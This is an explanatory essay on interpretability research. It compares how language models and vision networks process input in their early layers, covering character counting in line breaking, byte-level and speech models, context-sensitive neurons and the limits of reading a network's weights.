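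For most counts, two or three of the features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. This suggested that the ten features were parts of one continuous representation. To test this without using the features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in Layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Reconstructing the curve from the ten features alone gives nearly the same shape, with slight kinks.

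A curve in six dimensions keeps all the vectors at similar lengths while separating neighbouring counts. A straight line would be simpler, but each count would need a slightly longer vector than the one before, so either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the vectors for high counts would be enormous. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before most operations, which removes much of the information in a vector's length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other things.

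Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's learned position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, and suggested that this stability helps the model cope with rescaling.

The curve that represents the character count is easy to mistake for a straight line, because a linear probe can estimate the count with an R² of 0.985 after Layer 1. The probe's estimate is a weighted sum of the residual stream's values. Karkada and colleagues explain that when a model represents a quantity with sine waves, a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if no single direction represents the quantity.

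### Where the ripples come from

The curve bends unevenly. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors and counts somewhat further apart have opposed ones, but at still greater distances the vectors become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing. It appears as ripples when they plot the curve in three dimensions.

A simple model shows why this happens. Arrange the counts in a ring and suppose that each vector should resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. With 150 dimensions this is easy. With only five, the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If all five parts have equal weight, the similarity between two points separated by an angle Δ is

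$$\frac{1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

| Angle between the points | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 36° | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
| 180° | 0.20 |

Faster waves would cancel the unwanted similarities at large angles, but five dimensions have no room for them. The ripples are therefore a side effect of packing many distinct values into a small space. Gurnee and colleagues got the same effect when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers had already found that shape in representations of colours, dates and years.

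Similar curves appear in other networks. Olah predicted the ripples, and Gorton later observed them in InceptionV1's curve-detector features. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) showed that GPT-2's 1,024 learned position embeddings form a spiral.

In Karkada and colleagues' theory for words such as months and years, the ripples come from the faster waves, which have smaller amplitudes than the slow ones. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Neither version directly covers a character count, which isn't a word and so has no co-occurrence statistics of its own, but the packing argument does. Because that argument applies to any network that compresses an ordered quantity into a few dimensions, finding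 ripples in both InceptionV1 and Haiku is only weak evidence that the two compute in similar ways.

### Comparing the count with the line width

A count is useful only if the model can compare it with the width of the line. Newline tokens have separate features that represent the width of the line they end. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the count at the current token.

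The comparison is easiest to follow on a plain circle. Place count i at an angle of a × i and width k at an angle of a × k, with a small enough that the values don't go round more than once. The head's weights rotate the count forward by ε characters and then measure how well it lines up with the width:

$$\text{score}=\cos\big(a(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain on the line (k − i = ε). A head with ε = 8 would respond most at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 72 of an 80-character line. If the model stored the line length and current position along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising without a peak at the boundary.

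But a plain circle gives a blunt peak. If each character takes up 2 degrees, the score one character away from the peak is still 0.9994. The real curve has faster waves in its extra dimensions, which sharpen the peak.

The measurements are consistent with this account. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the boundary head's weights transform them, the maximum similarity rises to nearly 1 and occurs when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

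One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain on the line, because its output is much the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets. One head's output varies most between 5 and 15 characters remaining, and another's between 10 and 20. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or give more weight to recent lines.

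Features that detect the approaching line boundary appear about a third of the way through the network. They don't depend on the length of the next word, which the model takes into account much later. About 90 per cent of the way through, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can separate cases where the token fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, a token's position relative to this plane predicts whether a newline comes next with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because the next word can't be predicted with certainty.

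In the "aluminum" example, the feature that most influences the prediction is active when the next word is too long for the line. Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Other features do the opposite and suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues erased the dimensions that represent it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also erased the same number of random dimensions.

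The researchers also changed the model's character count without changing the text. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activity for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens consistent with each other. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model broke the line. A similar test on the number of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions, also worked. This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve to decide where lines end.

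### An illusion made of text

Gurnee and colleagues used what they knew about how the heads count to look for text that would disrupt the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@" in git diffs, which are records of changes to source code. There, "@@" marks a place where a character count might sensibly restart. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line the same length. The heads split their attention between the newline and "@@", and the model no longer predicted a newline correctly.

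To check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the newline prediction, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two places. Half the pairs repeated one character, and these were no more disruptive than mixed pairs. Most pairs lowered the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few pairs, including ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect, and most of these look like code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

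The effect also appeared when the prompt asked the model to compare the lengths of two texts. The model's answers were consistent with a count that started at the "@@". This is a demanding test of the explanation, because the researchers predicted the failure from the behaviour of particular heads before they saw it. But they used a single prompt for all 180 pairs, so the test doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary text.

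### Curve detectors, place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features with curve detectors in vision networks, which divide the range of orientations much as the count features divide the length of a line.

Researchers also compare the count features with place cells, each of which is active when an animal is in a particular place, such as one point along a narrow track. The features for characters remaining resemble boundary cells, which respond at particular distances from a wall. The count features cover wider ranges as the count grows, much as people and animals represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Karkada and colleagues suggest a link with grid cells, whose regular firing patterns researchers can describe as a combination of a few waves.

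Place cells and boundary cells represent where an animal is, rather than a simple property of the light, and they are in the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex, far from the eye. They are not sensory neurons, even in the loose sense that includes V1 cells. Of the three comparisons, only the one with curve detectors involves an early stage of vision. Gurnee and colleagues say that the biological analogies are imperfect and that some of what they found is specific to the residual stream. They also do not claim a direct analogy between the "@@" effect and human visual illusions, although they find the parallels suggestive.

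The tuning curves also depend partly on the tool that found them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. These quantities also lie on curves, and sparse autoencoders covered each curve with features that each respond to a limited stretch of it. In a temperature example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

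In Llama, the autoencoders used far more features than the number of dimensions required, and many of them overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some were active for one year in every ten and others represented the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this redundant coverage "dilution". Haiku's count features were more consistent, covering nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of three sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors these features, since no count can be below zero. Even so, they found three features for counts of about 20 to 45 that responded differently to line width.

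A sparse autoencoder can divide a smooth curve into what looks like a row of place cells, whether or not the network divides it that way. The curve itself is better evidence that Haiku represents position, because it appears in simple averages and affects the model's predictions when researchers change it.

### Open models have the curve, but in different layers

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the character count in models with downloadable weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due. They trained linear probes to read the count from each layer. At the layer where the probe did best, they averaged the activity for each count and calculated how much of the variance among those averages lay in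 three dimensions.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
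| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In most of the models, as in Haiku, positions lie in order along a smooth curve. Using publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2, Sinii and Balagansky also found features with hill-shaped tuning curves, including one in Llama that peaks near character 62. The 20 features that varied most with position had peaks spread over almost the whole line. The automatic descriptions of these features often left out their connection with position.

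Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can break lines. The largest GPT-2 was right 19.7 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Pythia 410M was right 63.8 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from how much wrapped text each model was trained on.

In most of the open models, three dimensions hold nearly all the variance, compared with six in Haiku. The count is always most readable in a layer beyond the first two, whereas in Haiku a probe can already read it almost perfectly after Layer 1.

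The test text may explain some of this. Every line in the T-Tech study had a maximum width of 150 characters, so the number of characters used and the number remaining always added up to 150. A probe trained on such text could be detecting either quantity. Haiku's boundary features, which represent the number remaining, appear about a third of the way through the network, so a probe that picks up both quantities might do best in later layers. Repeating the experiment with lines of many widths would test this.

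The probe scores also don't reliably indicate how well a model breaks lines. The probe reads the count better from Pythia 160M than from Pythia 410M, but the smaller model places far fewer newlines correctly. The Gemma 3 models break lines well, although the probe reads the count poorly from the one that Sinii and Balagansky examined. They did not change the count inside any model, so their results confirm that the curve is common, but not that open models use it to break lines as Haiku does.

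### Is this perception?

Gurnee and colleagues propose that early layers are better thought of as perceiving text than as detokenizing it. The proposal is partly about terminology, since they call the word "perception" more evocative. But they also make the factual claim that early layers recover properties of a text besides its words.

Haiku's early layers count characters, which doesn't join fragments into words, so "detokenization" is too narrow a description of what they do. Gurnee and colleagues also found features for the row and column of a table. Other features respond to how much room was left when a line ended early, which gives a clue to the next word. If a line stops 12 characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least 12 characters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fit.

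"Perception" is a less suitable word for how the model gets this information. An image network calculates edges from brightness values it receives, whereas Haiku counts letters it never receives. It adds up the rough length it has learned for each token, much as a walker might estimate distance by counting steps. Some animal perception also relies on inference, so the word could still apply, but Haiku's method is more like an animal's sense of its own location than like edge detection in V1.

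The term "perception" also suggests a clearer boundary between early and late layers than line breaking has. Haiku first estimates the character count in Layer 0, detects the approaching edge about a third of the way through its layers, and combines this with the next word near the final layers. Only the first step clearly belongs to the early layers, and in the open models the count is easiest to read somewhat later. "Perception" is still a reasonable name for a group of early tasks that includes counting characters and joining fragments, but it doesn't imply that a language model does them the way a vision network detects edges.

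## Where does the comparison with vision break down?

The most obvious weakness in the comparison with vision is that language models receive tokens, while image networks receive measurements of light. The two also differ in how far across the input their first layer reaches, in the order of their layers and in what they have to output.

### Pixels, tokens and bytes

Edge filters subtract neighbouring brightness values, but the numbers assigned to tokens are arbitrary, so subtracting them would be pointless. A single token such as "aluminum" also narrows down what a passage is about, while a single pixel reveals almost nothing about a photograph.

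The embedding gives the first layer some of that meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embeddings of two small language models with the output of their first two layers. In the ordinary model, related word forms already had similar embeddings, and the first two layers replaced this arrangement with one that reflected context. The other model computed its embeddings from each token's spelling, and the spelling-based arrangement survived both layers. The first layer of each model built no groups of related word forms that the embedding lacked. An image network needs many layers before its neurons respond to anything as meaningful as a word.

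One reply is that the tokeniser and the embedding table already perform the perceptual stage. If so, a model without a tokeniser should have early layers more like those of a vision network. Byte-level models, which receive text as bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), offer a test. In plain English text, each byte is one character.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and token-based transformers of the same sizes. At a billion parameters, the byte model swapped letters in a word correctly 99.6 per cent of the time and the token model only 9.6 per cent, which shows how much a tokeniser hides a word's spelling. On random strings of letters the token model reached 73.1 per cent, probably because its tokeniser cuts such strings into smaller pieces.

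To see how the byte model groups letters, the researchers had it copy phrases of six five-letter words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model attended to the same position while writing several successive letters of the copy. That position seems to hold a summary of the letters before it, much as the last fragment of a split word does in Llama.

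Wang and colleagues then tested whether later layers could work from such summaries alone. They divided the text into short spans, averaged the vectors within each span, and ran some of the layers on the averages, which cut the number of positions to about a quarter. The byte model did nearly as well as before when layers 21 to 27 of its 28 ran on the averages. Starting the averaging much earlier hurt it more. Averaging hurt the token model at almost every depth.

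Wang and colleagues conclude that the byte model builds local units by itself. The evidence is suggestive, but the model had help from its design and training. Its embeddings included information about short runs of bytes, and some of its layers contained a filter covering 16 positions. For the first 30 per cent of training, it also received averages of four neighbouring embeddings, which may have taught it to tolerate averaging. The token model had no such training. The comparison between the two models is also uneven because four bytes make up about one token, while four tokens often span several words.

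Text does have something like edges. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built a byte-level model called H-Net that divides text into chunks by comparing neighbouring positions. It scores a possible boundary before byte t as

$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t-1}}{\|q_t\|\,\|k_{t-1}\|}\right)$$

where q and k are learned projections of the vectors at byte t and the byte before it. The score is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposed. H-Net starts a new chunk when the score is at least 0.5. Like the filter (−1, 0, 1), this formula gives zero where neighbours match and a larger value where they differ.

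A version of H-Net with one level of chunks placed most boundaries at spaces. When the researchers removed the spaces, H-Net still often divided the text between words. In Wang and colleagues' byte models, most bytes were easy to predict from the preceding ones, and the uncertainty was concentrated near the boundaries of local units. Similarly, at an edge in a photograph, one pixel is a poor guide to the next.

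But Hwang and colleagues built the comparison of neighbours into H-Net and set a target for how many chunks it should make. Their results show that finding boundaries helps with modelling text, and that a network can learn where the boundaries are. The results don't show that an ordinary transformer would develop an edge detector for text, the way image networks do for photographs.

### Speech models do learn sensory filters

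Bytes of text are still symbols. The codes for "a" and "b" are 97 and 98, but the letters have no more in common than "a" and "z" do. A sound recording is more like an image, because it is a series of air-pressure measurements in which neighbouring values are usually similar.

Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, trained a speech recogniser on the raw waveforms of 960 hours of audiobooks. The first layer began with random weights and learned bandpass filters, each of which responds to a limited range of frequencies. These filters are a close counterpart, in sound, to AlexNet's edge filters, and they resemble Gammatone filters, which engineers modelled on human hearing. The network got 2.9 per cent of words wrong on clear test recordings and 5.9 per cent on harder ones, and the error rates were the same when the first layer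 started out as Gammatone filters.

The resemblance to hearing depends partly on the network's design. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023) examined the first layer of a different speech architecture and again found bandpass filters, but they were less like auditory filters, and several responded to more than one band. One possible reason is their length. Each filter covers only 10 samples of sound, too few to separate nearby frequencies, compared with 256 in the network that Vieting and colleagues trained.

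Researchers can also build the resemblance into a network. In *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks* (2021), Riad, Karadayi and colleagues gave a network filters with a fixed Gabor shape and let training choose their settings. After training on human speech, the settings were similar to those measured in the human auditory cortex. Only the settings count as a finding here, because the researchers chose the Gabor shape in advance.

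After the first filters, speech models also progress from simple features to more abstract ones, as vision models do. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared the layers of several speech models with known properties of the recordings. The earliest layers correlated strongly with spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time. Pronunciation was easiest to recover from layers below those that were best for grammar and meaning. The study suggests that speech models use most of their layers for local sounds, whereas text models start from word fragments and can use more of their layers for language.

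Sparse autoencoders find a similar range of features in speech models. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) found features for laughter, whispering and background noise as well as for meaning. Some of these features correlated with EEG recordings of people listening to speech.

Networks trained on light or sound therefore both learn filters like those of sensory systems. Language models probably lack such filters more because their input is made of symbols than because they are transformers. Without a tokeniser, the input is split into smaller symbols, but these still aren't measurements like those of light or sound.

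### A first layer that covers whole passages

A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch 11 pixels square, whereas the first attention layer of a language model can draw on every earlier token in its context. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) worked out how GPT-2 Small uses these earlier tokens.

Gibson split the attention that a first-layer head gives to an earlier position i into two factors:

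$$A_i\approx\frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)}$$

Here pᵢ is the positional kernel, the share of attention that position i would get if every token were the same, and c(xᵢ) is how strongly the token at position i attracts attention. For the six heads that Gibson studied most closely, this approximation typically put only about 5 per cent of the attention on the wrong positions.

The kernels in GPT-2 Small's first layer have three shapes. Local heads concentrate on the nearest tokens. Slowly decaying heads attend to a long stretch of text, giving gradually less weight to more distant tokens. Uniform heads weight all earlier positions about equally. A kernel's shape changes little as the current position moves along the text, and it depends only weakly on the current token.

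The sum in the denominator changes with the text, which makes it harder to read a head's behaviour from its weights, but it changes little for a head with a broad kernel. If the tokens were independent draws from one source, the denominator's variance would be proportional to the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is 1 for a head that puts all its attention on one position, and 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions. The standard deviation of the second head's denominator is therefore a tenth as large. For this reason, Gibson measured the denominators on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants.

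With the denominators fixed, the combined effect of six slowly decaying heads on a first-layer neuron becomes approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\,v(x_i)$$

where v(x) is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. The heads compute a weighted tally of the surrounding words, and the values of v come from the model's weights and the calibration text. Gibson used them to pick out at least 100 neurons that are especially sensitive to the surrounding text.

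One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its highest values belong to tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre" and "BBC", and its lowest to tokens such as "color", "program", "mom" and "Texas". To see how the tally works, suppose four tokens have these made-up values:

| Token | Kernel weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| program | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| colour | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
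| the | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| centre | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The total is 1.0, so the evidence favours Commonwealth English despite "program". The real neuron was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson's method can find neurons without first finding passages that activate them. Other neurons in the same layer respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

On 1,000 web texts, the estimated contribution of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution, and the median unexplained variance was about 14 per cent. The estimate was consistently too low on a passage from the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words. These tests replaced the current token with "the" and covered only the six heads' input to the neuron, not its full activity.

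The published list of neurons also omits some of the messier ones. Gibson used another language model to label the neurons and told it to leave out those whose top tokens were mostly fragments or oddities, or that seemed offensive. The detailed analysis covers one small model. Gibson warns that the method is harder to apply to models with rotary position encoding, where a head's preference between two tokens may change with their positions.

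Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that early features must be simple. GPT-2 Small has a neuron in the first of its 12 layers for the variety of English a writer uses, which is a property of a whole passage. Tallying cues across a passage in this way could also explain how an early neuron can respond to "die" in German but not in English.

However, GPT-2 computes this feature in a simple way that still resembles a filter. The neuron receives a weighted sum, and the model applies the same weights at every position in the text. Positive and negative values cancel when the evidence is mixed, much as the excitatory and inhibitory regions of a simple cell do. The window is also often fairly local in practice, because most first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small attend mostly to the previous 50 tokens.

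Shuffling the words in a passage changes the tally only slightly, through the kernel, whereas shuffling the pixels in a patch destroys an edge. The closest visual counterpart of Gibson's neuron is therefore a detector for the overall colour of a large region. A vision transformer could also compute that in its first attention layer, so the neuron's long reach comes from the architecture and not from language.

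### Simple detectors in later layers

In InceptionV1, the fifth layer receives only what the fourth layer passes on, so complex detectors have to come after the simple ones they use. The residual stream loosens this requirement. If x₀ is the embedding and Δₗ is what layer l adds, the stream that reaches layer L is

$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l<L}\Delta_l$$

The input to a neuron that computes f(w·x_L) therefore includes w·x₀, apart from the effect of rescaling. This is how the token detectors in OPT can work independently at many depths.

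*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found simple features well beyond the early layers of GPT-2. Features for single tokens were most common in early layers, and features for pairs became more common later. In layer 8 (the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers), most features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. This result may exaggerate how much of the layer's processing is simple, because the study also found that sparse autoencoders organise their features around the most frequent inputs, and because a feature that responds to a common sequence may also respond to something more abstract.

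Experiments with architecture test more directly whether layers need a strict order. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 12-layer models from scratch on a billion words. Some layers worked on every byte, while others worked only at word boundaries and added their results to the residual stream. The usual design puts the word-level layers in the middle, so the model builds words from bytes and then turns them back into bytes. Edman and Fraser also tried alternating the two kinds of layer.

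| Arrangement | General language tests | Character tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All layers byte-level | 41.2% | 62.6% |
| Six word-level layers in the middle | 38.9% | 26.4% |
| Six word-level layers, alternating with byte-level ones | 40.5% | 12.7% |
| Ten word-level layers in the middle | 39.8% | 0.1% |
| The same, but with byte-level attention throughout | 39.7% | 44.0% |

On general tests, the alternating model did slightly better than the strictly hierarchical one. It did worse on character tasks, such as inserting a letter into a word, but with 24 layers it scored slightly higher on these too (69.5 against 67.5 per cent). Restoring byte-level attention raised the score on character tasks from almost zero to 44 per cent (last two rows of the table), which shows that later layers can make good use of individual letters.

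Edman and Fraser worked with small models, and the differences on general tests were small. All their models began and ended with a byte-level layer. The experiment shows that a model can do without a strict progression from bytes to words, but the researchers controlled only which positions each layer worked on, not what it computed there.

Some order remains because some steps depend on others. For example, a model can't use a word before assembling it from fragments, and Busigin and Pinter found that this assembly is concentrated in the first 6 to 30 per cent of layers, at a depth that varies with position encoding. A residual stream allows simple detectors to appear in late layers, but in vision transformers, which also have one, detectors for colours and lines are still most common in early layers.

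A language model's early layers can also matter more than later layers that do similar work. When Yang and colleagues split text into characters, they could recover only about a quarter of the original tokens from the early layers of Llama 3.2 3B, but the model's answers depended far more on these tokens than on those that became recoverable in later layers.

### Turning words back into tokens

A language model has to write with the same tokens it reads. To produce "stragglers", a model whose tokeniser splits the word into "st|rag|glers" must predict three tokens. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of one model that is active on "st" and raises the probability of "rag". Another is active on "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "n|app|ies". They call this re-tokenization. In effect, each neuron adds a word to the output vocabulary, but the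 word is available only in certain contexts.

This mirrors the early neurons that join "Trend" and "ing". Elhage and colleagues call the relation between early and late layers a duality, but describe the whole picture as "very preliminary".

In the comparison with motor neurons, the scores of the possible next tokens correspond to muscles. Multiplying a late neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces these scores shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. For an early neuron, this calculation leaves out what later layers do with its output.

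However, the division between sensory and motor neurons is not sharp. In a model with only one layer, every neuron has to both respond to the input and influence the output. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and raises the probability of more base64 text. In deeper models, early token detectors such as the "weather" neuron in OPT also promote likely next tokens. In animals, motor neurons are the only route from the nervous system to the muscles, whereas a late neuron in a language model makes a small change to a prediction already in the residual stream.

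An image classifier has little need for anything like re-tokenization. It processes a photograph once and scores each class, such as a breed of dog. Its last weights raise and lower particular scores, but each class is a complete answer, so the classifier doesn't have to turn "dog" back into fur, edges and pixels, or produce its answer in parts.

This contrast has more to do with the training task than with the difference between images and text. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* measured how closely each layer of a speech model resembles the sound features that enter its transformer. In wav2vec 2.0, which learns by recovering hidden parts of those features, the resemblance falls in the middle layers and rises again near the end. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in BERT, a text model that learns by filling in missing words. In OpenAI's Whisper, which learns to transcribe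 speech, the resemblance keeps falling. In models with random weights, it changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not explain these patterns.

Like an image classifier, Whisper produces a different kind of output from its input. But the measurements cover only its encoder, which processes the sound. A separate decoder writes the transcript as word fragments, so any re-tokenization would happen there.

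## What can researchers carry over from vision to language models?

Methods that worked on image networks might also work on language models, even though text differs from images. Interpretability researchers developed four habits from studying the early layers of vision networks: reading weights directly, sorting neurons into families, treating the single neuron as the unit of study, and expecting deeper layers to be as clear as the first ones. Each habit relies on a different fact about image networks, so each has to be tested separately on language models.

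### Reading weights next to the input

Researchers can view a first-layer image filter as a picture because each weight applies to one pixel value. Among image patches x of equal overall strength, the weighted sum w·x is largest when x has the same pattern as the weights w, so the picture shows the patch that excites the filter most.

The weights of a language model's neuron apply to the numbers in the residual stream, and no single one of those numbers has a fixed meaning. Suppose an engineer rotated every vector in the stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it or write to it. Normalisation aside, the model would compute exactly what it did before, although every weight would look different. The product of a neuron's weights and a token's embedding survives this change. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token t, then

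$$s_t=w\cdot e_t$$

is what that token contributes to the neuron's weighted sum. Calculating it for the whole vocabulary gives a ranked list of tokens, which is the counterpart of the picture.

Here is a made-up neuron with three tokens and two-number embeddings, before and after someone rotates everything by 90 degrees:

| Token | Embedding | Score with w = (2, −1) | Rotated embedding | Score with w = (1, 2) |
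|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 1) | 5 | (−1, 3) | 5 |
| blue | (1, 3) | −1 | (−3, 1) | −1 |
| of | (−2, 0) | −4 | (0, −2) | −4 |

The scores identify a detector for "red" in both versions, while the weights alone reveal nothing.

Attention can make this reading wrong. In the phrase "navy blue", a head might add (3, 0) to the stream at "blue", making it (4, 3). The score is then 8 − 3 = 5, so the neuron responds to "blue" as strongly as to "red", which the list doesn't show.

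Normalisation causes a different problem. A simple version divides each vector by its length before it reaches the neuron, so "red" scores 5/√10, or 1.58. If a head adds (2, 4) at "red", the neuron's weights give this addition a score of zero, but the vector becomes (5, 5) and its length grows to 7.07. The neuron's input therefore drops to 0.71, less than half of what it was.

In Pythia models, the first MLP receives only the current token, so neither problem arises there. Most other first layers receive a mixture.

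### Large weights that do nothing useful

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a model with one layer and no normalisation, which should be close to the ideal case for reading weights. They used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates an MLP using a larger set of features. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get the direct connection between every token, position, feature and output. This expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

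One feature in the model responds to newlines in blocks of computer code, but its list of token scores is badly misleading. The newline token has only a weak positive score, far down the list, while various other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative scores. This is because attention brings in evidence that the text is code, which excites the feature at newlines and other whitespace alike. The negative scores then cancel the excitation everywhere except at newlines. A researcher who looked only for the highest-scoring tokens would miss how the feature works.

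Other connections are useless. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the model's outputs promotes "utions", even though it never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights and attribute them to superposition. The model must fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, so the tokens overlap, and a connection that helps one token produces stray connections to others. This doesn't happen in AlexNet's first layer, where every pixel value has its own weight.

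Some features are easy to read despite the interference. A feature for Chinese text has its largest output connections to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But it is hard to know in advance whether a feature will be easy to read. Turner and colleagues ranked connections by how much they change the model's predictions on real text. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss of about 3.3 nats by only about 0.01. But nearly half of a random sample of connections helped at least slightly, so tens of millions would remain to explain in a one-layer model.

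Even in vision models, the weights of deeper layers were hard to interpret. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied the weights of successive layers together, leaving out the nonlinear steps, to see which earlier features a deep neuron responds to. This helped explain a neuron that detects black-and-white centres, because its expanded weights clearly favoured an absence of colour in the middle. The method failed for boundary detectors, which respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Without the nonlinear steps, the two directions cancel out, and fine texture seems to have no influence.

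Reading a language model's weights is therefore useful for forming hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. It helped Gibson find a neuron for Commonwealth English, and it helped Kamoda and colleagues find which fragments attract each other's attention. Testing with controlled inputs carries over from vision more reliably as a way to confirm hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues used rewrapped prose to test line breaking, much as vision researchers had used artificial curves to test curve detectors.

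### What plays the part of rotation?

According to Elhage and colleagues, symmetry can simplify the circuits of vision models by as much as 50 times. The saving comes from counting pairs of neurons. Two successive layers with ten curve detectors each have 100 pairs to explain. But turning both members of a pair by the same angle leaves the connection between them essentially unchanged, apart from turning its spatial pattern too. Olah and colleagues write this as

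$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where T is the turn. Only the angle between the two detectors matters, which leaves ten cases instead of 100. The saving equals the size of the family. A family with ten orientations and five hues would have 50 members, and its 2,500 pairs would shrink to 50 cases.

A short rule can describe a whole table of weights. In one set of colour detectors, each neuron receives positive weights from neurons that detect the same hue, negative weights from those that detect slightly different hues, and weights near zero from those that detect very different hues.

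Even in vision, the saving has limits. Researchers have to find the families by hand, and some members are missing or have slightly different connections. Rotated copies also become less common in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, are more typical there, and they save at most a factor of two.

Symmetry across positions carries over from vision to language models almost intact. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so researchers don't have to study thousands of shifted copies of one detector. Olah and colleagues count this among the biggest advantages they have over neuroscientists. A transformer likewise applies the same neurons at every token position.

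Rotation has no obvious equivalent. Elhage and colleagues suggest language as a candidate, because many early neurons detect "token X in language Y", such as "die" in German. If this is a real family, the input weights might split into two parts:

$$w_{XY}=u_X+v_Y$$

One part would recognise the token and the other the language. A thousand tokens in 20 languages would then need 1,020 parts instead of 20,000 separate explanations. Elhage and colleagues noticed the pattern but did not study it in detail, and this formula is only the simplest form the pattern could take.

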